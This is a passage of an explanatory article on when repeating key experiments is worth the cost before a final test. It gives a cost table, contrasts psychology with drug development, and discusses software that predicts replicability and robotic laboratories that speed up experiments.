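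| Step | Number needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first link | 4.2 | $210,000 |
| Repeat the second link | 2.0 | $100,000 |
| Run the final test | 1 | $1,000,000 |

On a fixed budget, the laboratory could test about three times as many sound hypotheses. This assumes that replications always give the right answer, which they don't. The advantage also disappears once a replication costs about half as much as the final test. A psychologist may therefore do better to test a new idea directly, while a drug company should repeat the key experiments before a trial, as Bayer and Amgen did.

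Each replication also provides an example for training software to predict which other findings will hold up, and such examples seemed to help in the Predicting Replicability Challenge.

Robots could make some replications much cheaper and faster. Noahpinion quotes an estimate that a researcher might test 20 to 30 mixtures in a good month, while the robotic laboratory that worked with GPT-5 tested 6,000 in each round. That laboratory measured a glowing protein, a task unusually well suited to a machine. Robots could probably speed up many experiments on cells too. Experiments on animals are harder to speed up, and in the cancer biology project even the replications that the team completed took nearly four years on average. A study that followed people's diets and heart disease for 20 years would take another 20 to repeat.
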